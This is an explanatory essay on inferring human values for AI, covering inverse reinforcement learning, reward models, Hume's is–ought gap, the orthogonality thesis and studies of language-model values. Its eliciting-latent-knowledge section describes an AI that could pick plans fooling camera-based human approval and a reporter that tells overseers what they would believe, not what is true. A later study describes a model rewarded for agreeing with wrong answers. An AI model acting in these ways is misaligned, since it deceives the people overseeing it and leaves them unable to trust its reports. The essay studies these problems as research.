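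Whether that would be enough depends on identifiability, meaning whether the available data could in principle single out one answer. If two accounts of a person's values predict exactly the same data, more data of that kind can't show which is right.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out early methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The approach is attractive because a reward can carry over to new situations. For example, an AI that had learned that a driver likes short, quiet routes could plan them in a city where copying her past turns would be useless.

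One difficulty with the method is that a reward of zero for everything the driver does fits her behaviour perfectly, because every route then earns the maximum possible. It would fit anyone else's behaviour too. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "silly", but the data can't exclude them. Ng and Russell therefore looked for rewards under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives. This rule is sensible, but it is an assumption about drivers that doesn't come from the record of their trips.

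Some other ambiguities are harmless, such as doubling every reward, which changes no decision. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem about a kind that can cause trouble. Suppose an AI credits the driver with five points for taking a bridge into the city centre and deducts five when she leaves the centre. If all her trips start and end in the suburbs, the points cancel and her routes can't show whether they exist. If the city then reroutes the bridge past the centre, the AI will expect her to go out of her way to cross it, because she would gain five points without later losing them.

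Watching people in several environments can remove this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows that observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or the same person at two levels of patience, can narrow down the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that what an observer can learn depends on which differences between options the environment allows. If every quiet road in a city is also flat, no number of trips will show whether a driver wants quiet roads or flat ones. Trips in a city with quiet, hilly roads could show which the driver wants.

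Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations from as few as two environments can be enough to infer a transferable reward. Their method chooses the environment that should reveal the most about what is still uncertain. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed.

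The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the researchers already know. If a driver avoids a street because she once had an accident there, and no feature records this, the method will attribute her choice to something else. It also assumes that she chooses optimally, apart from a known amount of randomness. If she doesn't, the method's guarantee weakens in proportion to how far she falls short. The guarantee is therefore more reassuring for a skilled driver than for people who regularly do things they regret.

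### Three explanations of a cake habit

Suppose Maria eats cake every evening and says every morning that she wants to stop. An AI meant to help her has a complete record of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide any explanation of such a record into two parts. The reward *R* represents what is good for her. The planner *p* is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is her behaviour. The AI can observe π, but not *p* or *R*.

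| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for abstaining | Planner | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Buy cake |
| Weak-willed dieter | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher reward unless cake is within reach | Keep cake out of the house |
| Contrarian | −1 | 0 | Always picks the lower reward | Prevent whatever she chooses |

Suppose Maria eats cake every evening and says every morning that she wants to stop. She could be a dieter who gives in to temptation, a cake lover, or a contrarian who acts against her own interests. Her statements don't settle which she is, because speaking is also behaviour and each explanation can account for it. The dieter says she wants to stop because it is true. The cake lover might say it because she enjoys the sympathy, and the contrarian might say it because she would be better off keeping quiet.

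Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner (a procedure for turning rewards into behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward. They show this by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. A person's behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can act against its reward in any environment.

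The AI also cannot find a safe compromise. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem which implies that, whatever the AI does, its loss under some possible reward would be at least half the worst loss any behaviour could cause.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule doesn't identify the right explanation when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, even though the rule seems to favour the cake lover or the dieter over the contrarian.

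Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Maria's behaviour is a million bits long. Any explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. Now consider three explanations that nobody would accept:

- She earns a point for doing exactly what she does, and always picks the higher reward.
- She loses a point for doing exactly what she does, and always picks the lower reward.
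- Nothing is good or bad for her, and she just behaves this way.

Each adds only a few lines to the million bits, so each is about as short as an explanation can be.

A sensible explanation would have to count eating the cake, but not phoning her mother, as a mistake, and specify how strongly each bias affects each choice. For instance, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If details like this take another 50,000 bits to describe, a preference for simplicity counts against the sensible explanation.

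Even if Maria's brain really does contain wants and weaknesses, so that the shortest program for her behaviour has to describe them, one of the three bad explanations could be only a few bits longer than that program. It could contain the whole program and use it to generate her behaviour, without interpreting any of its parts as her wants or weaknesses.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the bad explanations are nearly as short as possible, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, citing evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures and that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. But even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would not be enough to single out the sensible explanation. Reversing the sign of every reward, and having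 the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, gives an explanation of about the same length that fits the behaviour equally well. An AI that chose the reversed version would work against everything Maria wants.

Yet people judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. For example, Maria's friends may assume that what she says calmly in the morning is better evidence of what she wants than what she does in front of a cake.

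### Assumptions about human error

AI researchers usually assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose an option with probability proportional to *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the option's reward. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when it is large, they nearly always choose the option with the highest reward.

Suppose Maria now eats cake on 90% of evenings. The formula implies that

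β × (reward for eating − reward for abstaining) = ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.2.

If β is positive, eating must have the higher reward, so Maria is a cake lover. The formula fits just as well if β is negative, which makes her a contrarian. The researcher decides which she is by choosing the sign of β before seeing any data. Villin and colleagues make the same choice when they assume a known amount of randomness.

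*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with the context, so that choices probably affected by a bias count for less. This helps when researchers know where people tend to go wrong. But as long as β stays positive, the model still infers that Maria loves cake, only with less certainty. To recognise a dieter, the model has to include a systematic human error, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure. Some researchers have built models that estimate such biases together with preferences.

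*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. Researchers have tried adding detail to these models by hand and learning them from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when a model is learned from behaviour alone, so some of the evidence about what counts as an error has to come from sources other than behaviour.

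An observer who assumes little about how people choose can infer only a limited amount about their values from their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what suits them. If the observer assumes only that their choices become about as good as the best available in the long run, the observer can identify their favourite action in each situation, but generally can't tell how they rank the others. For example, an AI could learn that someone likes tea best without learning whether she would rather have coffee or water when the tea runs out.

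An observer can sometimes expose a bias by intervening. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results she perceives. Suppose she has two apps that work 80% and 40% of the time, but she notices only half of their successes. She will behave exactly like a user who notices every success and whose apps work 40% and 20% of the time. An AI that sees just her choices can only guess which kind of user she is.

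Confirmation bias is easier to detect. A user with this bias tends to see her favourite app's failures as successes. If the AI makes that app fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on it and a biased one will probably carry on. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer can make this test as reliable as they like if the user starts out confident enough in the app. The test doesn't work on the user who misses half the successes, because she recognises failures as well as an unbiased user does.

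The proofs assume that the AI already knows how users learn and what bias to look for. The test also requires the AI to sabotage something the user relies on, which few users would agree to.

### Approval depends on what people can see

Even someone who pursues her goals without mistakes can judge only what she can see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video people approve of. People would also approve of the video if the plan replaced the diamond with a good fake. We therefore can't tell from their approval alone whether they want the diamond to be safe or only want a video that shows a safe diamond.

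But to predict the video, the AI has to represent what happens in the vault, including any tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report such facts. Developers could add a component called a reporter to the network to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, then hope it stayed accurate on harder ones.

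Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts what the network represents about the vault into terms people use. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever people are right, so correct labels can't distinguish them. The answers differ when a video fools people, but then nobody can supply the correct label. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

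Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work even in the worst case, and they don't claim that training would produce the simulator. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for ideas. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers depend closely on the details of the network's internal state, since a simulator needs only the video. The Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator uses those details as random numbers to pick among the things a person might believe. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without reporting what that state represents.

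Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, told a model how reliable its evaluator was. The model judged whether users' answers to one-digit addition problems were correct, and it earned points for agreeing even when the user was wrong. Each training example stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In the final test, the model was told that the evaluator could not be swayed at all, a description it had never seen in training. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions, although three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement.

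This suggests that a model can sometimes learn to separate the truth from what pleases an evaluator. But the researchers knew the answer to every sum and used it to set the rewards. With the vault, developers wouldn't have the answers for the cases that matter most.

### One reward for many people

Reward models for language models usually combine comparisons made by many people into a single reward. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score and applies the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when people's choices depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects those choices but isn't given to the reward model. A common example is who made each choice.

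They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and find this information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them. To the other 20% it is worth 10. The average benefit is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2,

so by this measure the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, which gives the information a learned reward of ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ −1.4 relative to saying nothing.

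A comparison records which option a person prefers but not how strongly, so the data would look the same if the information were worth 10,000 to each low-income student. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

With more than two answers, the learned reward ranks them by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins against the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an answer that beats every other head to head may not rank first under this method.

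*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that this can happen even when all the raters want the same thing. Suppose answer A is the best, B is a little worse and C contains a serious error. Raters spot the error easily when they compare C with B, and choose B 73% of the time. The error is harder to notice beside A, so they choose A over C only 55% of the time. They also choose A over B 55% of the time. A wins both comparisons with an average of 55%, but B averages 59% (45% against A and 73% against C), so the learned reward ranks B first.

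Raters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good or because the difference is hard to see. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the answers equal value in both cases. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate what raters value from how closely they looked and what they tend to choose by default. Xing also found cyclic patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The patterns are too large to be sampling noise, and a single score per answer can't represent them. Limited attention would explain them, but differences in taste might too.

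Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on real data. In half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves, without labels to distinguish them, scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. The researchers then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range. This cut the figure to 13%, with little loss in recognising helpful answers. A wide range can be a sign that raters were applying different standards, but it doesn't show which standard developers should use.

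Asking people other kinds of questions can recover some of what comparisons leave out. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons can't determine both an answer's average score and how much people's scores for it vary. Also asking people whether each answer meets a low standard and a high one can determine both, if the scores follow a bell curve. Reactions to the Pell Grant information don't follow one, since most people are slightly annoyed and a few benefit greatly.

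### How much accuracy is enough?

Inferred rewards can be useful even when nobody can show that they are the right ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system for Google Maps that learned people's route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Many rewards would fit those trips, but on familiar roads they would mostly lead to similar recommendations. Drivers also tend to choose routes that suit them fairly well, and a bad recommendation usually delays them by a few minutes.

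Economists use similar methods to predict how people will respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The study inferred people's preferences from the cars they bought, kept and sold, and predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The claim about benefits depends on the assumption that people buy cars that are good for them, but the emissions forecast requires only a good prediction of what they will buy and how far they will drive.

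This distinction matters more when an AI finds options far from anything in the data, because reward functions that rank familiar choices the same way may rank new ones differently. It can also matter for familiar choices. An AI that only has to predict whether Maria will eat cake tonight can use any explanation that fits her past behaviour, but an AI that does her shopping has to decide whether to buy the cake.

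## Whether knowing the facts settles what to value

Suppose an AI had a complete record of Maria's life and knew exactly how cake would affect her health, mood and friendships. It would still need a view of how much each matters before deciding whether to buy the cake. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in 1740, when he complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step.

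### What the gap between "is" and "ought" means

Philosophers usually read Hume as claiming that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. For example, "Cake raises Maria's blood sugar" does not entail "Maria ought not to eat cake". The conclusion follows if you add the premise "Maria ought not to eat anything that raises her blood sugar", but that premise is itself about what ought to be.

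The claim is false in this simple form, as the logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960. Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, gives one of Prior's examples. "The English commonly drink tea" entails "Either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot." If the second statement is moral, a fact has entailed a moral conclusion. If it isn't, then it and "The English don't commonly drink tea" are both non-moral, and together they entail the moral conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

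Russell (2022), in *How to prove Hume's Law*, proved a more careful version of the law. In the standard logic of obligation, something ought to be so if it is so in every ideal world. You can therefore test a sentence by holding the facts fixed and changing which worlds count as ideal. This can change whether a normative sentence is true, but not whether a factual one is. As Pigden explains the result, premises whose truth never changes in this way can't entail a conclusion whose truth does, unless the premises make the conclusion true whatever the ideals are. Prior's first inference falls under this exception, because if tea-drinking is common, the "either/or" sentence is true under any ideals.

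The theorem doesn't show that values are mere opinions. Pigden points out that a similar proof shows that facts about the past never entail facts about the future, yet nobody concludes that claims about the future can't be true. If there are moral facts, the theorem implies only that people can't deduce them from non-moral facts by logic alone.

Facts can still change what people should do, given what they value. A helpline manager who wants to solve callers' problems has a reason to drop a script once she learns it doesn't work. A community that keeps a rule only to please its ancestors' ghosts loses its reason for the rule when it learns there are no ghosts.

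Facts can also end disputes that only look moral. Suppose two managers argue about whether long calls are fair to the people waiting, but both want to solve as many callers' problems as possible. A trial showing that long calls prevent repeat calls could settle the argument. The trial would not help if one manager thought lonely callers deserved the time and the other didn't.

### A bank that might fail

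A bank owes 100 depositors $1 each. It has $30 in cash and loans that will be worth $75 next year but would fetch only $40 today. If 30 people withdraw now, the cash covers them, and next year the loans will cover the other 70. By selling some loans early, the bank could survive 35 withdrawals but not 36. If everyone withdraws now, the bank must sell all its loans and can pay each depositor only 70 cents.

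An AI notices this before the public does. It could publish the figures, stay silent, look for someone to rescue the bank, or help its owner profit by betting against the bank's shares. It has the same data in each case.

A rule such as "leave depositors with as much money as possible" would narrow the choice. Suppose publishing would certainly start a run on the bank, and the chance of a run is otherwise 20%. If the AI stays silent, each depositor can expect 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $0.70, or 94 cents, compared with 70 cents if it publishes. But a rule that people have a right to know about risks to their savings favours publishing, and a rule of serving the owner favours the bet. The AI could learn the consequences of each option from better data, but not which rule to follow.

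More knowledge might reveal an option that nearly everyone likes. For example, a lender could put in $70 today, enough to pay every depositor in full, and collect $75 from the loans next year. Someone might still object that rescues encourage banks to hold too little cash.

Publishing a forecast can also change the facts. If the AI predicts a bank run and people believe it, they rush to withdraw their money and cause the run. If it predicts calm and they believe that, few withdraw. Either forecast would come true if believed, so an AI that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to avoid the one that ruins the bank.

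### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Two AIs may understand banking equally well but use that knowledge for different goals, one to bet against a bank and the other to find a lender. Bostrom (2012) generalises this in *The Superintelligent Will* as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His main argument is that this skill can serve any goal, such as curing a disease or counting the grains of sand on a beach.

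Hume's theory of motivation also supports the thesis. Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, so an AI could learn everything and still want only to count grains of sand. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. The AI might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. It might be highly intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate action. Or it might work so differently from people that it had nothing like beliefs and desires.

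The thesis allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a system that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. Both claims concern only whether such agents are possible, not how likely they are.

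*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls stories about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic, because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. Current training gives some evidence that the two can be separated. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at maximising almost any reward, including one earned by moving in circles in a video game. But he leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system with a broad range of real-world skills.

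### Would a well-informed reasoner find moral truth?

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. Some compare ethics with mathematics, where people in different cultures have proved the same theorems. If cruelty is wrong in the way that 7 is prime, a better reasoner should become surer of it and might correct moral mistakes that people still make. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow the objective values whatever its designers want. It would disagree with people only where people were wrong. (The paper puts this at "a decent chance", since nobody knows how anyone discovers such values.)

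This argument depends on three claims: moral facts exist, enough intelligence would find them, and finding them would motivate the AI to act on them. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to warn the bank's depositors. If there is no moral fact about what it should do, it has nothing to discover. If there is a fact but intelligence isn't enough to find it, even a brilliant AI could get the answer wrong. And if the AI finds the fact but isn't motivated by it, it could know that it should warn the depositors and still bet against the bank instead.

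The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström has shown how a moral realist might connect knowing moral truths with wanting to act on them. Moral internalism, in a strong form, says that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. If internalism is true, there are moral truths, and a superintelligence would know them, then it would want to act on them. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in the nature of morality leaned toward realism and 41% toward internalism. The share leaning toward both could be anywhere from 6% to 41% based on those figures alone, and Dung thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism.

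Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a professor of ethics is unmoved by her own conclusions, a strong internalist says that she isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong, however well she writes about it. The same would be true of a superintelligence that said "killing is wrong" and then killed everyone, but its lack of sincere moral judgement wouldn't prevent the killing. For the argument to work, a realist would have to show that an AI without sincere moral judgement must also be worse at prediction or planning.

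Peter Railton, a realist, suggested in 2020 that learning to notice what matters ethically and learning to notice what matters as evidence may depend on each other in practice. He cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths to support this. Dung answers that even perfect moral reasoning wouldn't give an AI a motive to change its goal. That defends orthogonality as a claim about what is possible. But most highly capable systems might still turn out decent if the training that produces broad competence also tends to produce moral concern. Only evidence about real systems could show whether it does.

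Constructivists think moral truths follow from the commitments people take on by reasoning about what to do. Christine Korsgaard, following Immanuel Kant, argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own capacity to choose, and can't consistently deny that the same capacity matters in others. On this view, an AI that cheated the depositors would contradict itself, whatever its original goal. Allan Gibbard objects that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering.

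Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that designers can't completely specify even a goal like "make paperclips" in advance. It leaves open, for example, whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long. The AI would therefore have to work out what its final goal was. Petersen argues that it could do this by making its goals and beliefs fit together, and that this allows reasoning to change what it ultimately wants.

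He supports this with an example from Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner. But Sharon Street imagines a woman with the same indifference, Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday arrives, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that she is bad at planning even by Bostrom's standard.

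The example makes a good case that some strange goals would be unstable in an agent that plans ahead. It doesn't apply to Gibbard's Caligula, whose desire for others' suffering doesn't change from day to day. Petersen thinks that coherence and certain beliefs any superintelligence would have are together enough for ethical behavior. That requires a step from caring about one's own future aims to caring about other people's, and Caligula seems able to refuse it without contradicting himself.

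### What people would want if they knew more

Designers could try to avoid the question of objective moral truth by asking what people would want if they were better informed. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

Railton's 1986 version asks what a fully informed Maria would want the actual Maria to want. This can differ from what the informed Maria would want for herself, because she might easily resist cake but would know that the actual Maria needs it out of the house.

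Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to everyone in 2004. In his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agreed. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) recounts one of his thought experiments, in which religious fundamentalists are about to finish the first superintelligent AI. They imagine that an atheist was building it instead. A method that both sides could accept would not build either side's beliefs into the AI.

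David Sobel objected to such accounts in 1994. To choose well between life as a nun and life as a chef, Maria would have to know what each is like from the inside, but nobody can hold both points of view at once. If she lived them in turn, memories of the first life would colour the second, and if she forgot the first, she couldn't compare them. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that a person who had been through all this might be so unlike Maria that Maria would have no reason to take her advice.

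These objections are less damaging if the AI corrects only a few specific mistakes. It could reasonably assume that a depositor who wrongly thinks her savings are insured would want to know the truth. But even full information about the bank wouldn't determine what she would want to do. She would want to leave her money in if she expected other depositors to do the same, and to withdraw before them if she expected them to withdraw.

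*A theory of appropriateness* raises a different doubt about Yudkowsky's proposal, which suggests that people disagree about morality only because they misunderstand something, haven't had time to think, or are acting on impulses their best selves would reject. The paper denies that there is a shared human core beneath these disagreements. If it is right, people's informed wishes about the bank might still conflict. An AI that acted only on shared wishes would then do nothing, which here means staying silent.

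Agreement among informed people would not close Hume's gap between facts and values either, because what they would want is a fact about them. "Do what informed people would want" may be a good rule, but somebody has to choose it, since it doesn't follow from that fact alone.

### When agreed facts leave no single ranking

Suppose the depositors fall into three equal groups that accept all the same facts but rank the options differently.

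| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Publish | Rescue | Stay silent |
| B | Rescue | Stay silent | Publish |
| C | Stay silent | Publish | Rescue |

Two of the three groups prefer publishing to a rescue, two prefer a rescue to silence, and two prefer silence to publishing. Each option therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others, so majority voting ranks none of them first.

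Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules can't avoid every problem of this kind. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking. The rule should put one option above another if everyone does, and should compare any two options using only how people rank those two. Arrow showed that a rule can meet all these conditions only by making one person a dictator.

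*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that humanity has no coherent objective for an AI to serve. That goes somewhat too far, because the theorem covers rules that use only rankings. If the AI also knew how much each depositor stood to gain or lose, it could add up the amounts. But someone would still have to decide how to compare one person's loss with another's, and whether the total is what matters.

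Even if we could measure welfare exactly, we would still face hard choices about what to value, as an example from population ethics shows. Imagine a population of 100 people who each have a welfare of 100. Adding 100 more people whose lives are worth living, at 40 each, hardly seems to make things worse if nobody else is affected. Changing everyone's welfare to 75 then seems better, because welfare is more equal and the total rises from 14,000 to 15,000. So 200 people at 75 seem better than 100 at 100. Repeating these steps can lead to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, without any step seeming to make things worse. Parfit called this result the repugnant conclusion.

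Ranking populations by average welfare avoids it but has strange results of its own. If ten people have a welfare of 100, adding ten happy people at 50 lowers the average to 75. Adding one person in agony at −100 lowers it only to about 82, so adding the person in agony ranks higher.

Philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of plausible judgements. An AI with a formula that scores every outcome must therefore violate at least one judgement in each set. It could instead leave some outcomes unranked or divide its confidence among several rankings, in which case the theorems set a minimum on how uncertain it must be. This may be more honest than a single score, but the AI must still choose between publishing and staying silent even when it can't rank them.

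### Do more capable models share values?

If intelligence led to moral truth, more capable AI systems should agree more about values. Some evidence suggests they do. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of 500 possible outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The estimated values were more alike among more capable models.

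Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Each answer reflected one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence, and the researchers counted how often each model favoured each value. The correlation between any two models' counts was at least 0.99, while between pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. But each person answered only about 110 questions, while most models answered tens of thousands, so some of the variation among people was noise. Models with similar overall counts can also disagree about individual dilemmas.

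Models disagree about hard cases. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models on 100 moral questions. They all gave the same verdict on 79, but on the other 21 their agreement was close to chance. When the models reasoned before answering, an average of 6.7 of the ten model pairs agreed on those 21, up from 5.4. Agreement would probably have risen in a second round even without reasoning, because Madur chose these questions for the models' disagreement in the first, so the increase might not be a sign that reasoning brings models together.

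When Zhang and colleagues set values against each other, the models' priorities differed by company. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini favoured emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that ten leading models put 18 dilemmas in broadly the same order, but that when one model departed from the others, it did so consistently.

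Models may also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found that three leading models matched the majority verdict of human judges on 88% to 89% of moral questions. The researchers also asked which principles supported each verdict about everyday wrongs. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap was 0.69 among the models, 0.42 among the people, and only 0.35 between models and people. (The reasons a model states may not be what produced its answer.)

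Suppose a person and an AI both object to betting against the bank, the person because it betrays depositors' trust and the AI because it would cost them money. This difference could matter in a new case. If a rescuer guaranteed all the deposits, the AI might drop its objection and the person might not.

Values might also change as a system modifies itself. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write and revise their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and decided when to stop. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in all six models' prompts and lasted through one run of more than 100 revisions. The models agreed less on when they had improved enough to stop. The two Claude models stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine. The experiment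 changed the prompts but not the models' weights, and Stroganov measured the content of the prompts rather than how the models behaved.

All these models had already learned from human writing and been trained as helpful assistants, which could explain much of their agreement. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data made their models' values more alike. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that values clustered more tightly in later generations of three model families, but that training models to follow instructions shifted their values in different directions. Further training can also deliberately change a model's values. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%.

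Models also often agree when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. We can find shared errors on those questions by checking an answer key, but no such key exists for ethics.

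Some of the values Mazeika and colleagues found are hard to defend. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If every other model made the same trade, that would be reason to look for a common flaw in their training. Agreement would be better evidence of moral truth if it came from systems that had learned from very different material, under different rewards, and could give arguments people could check. None of these experiments tested such systems.
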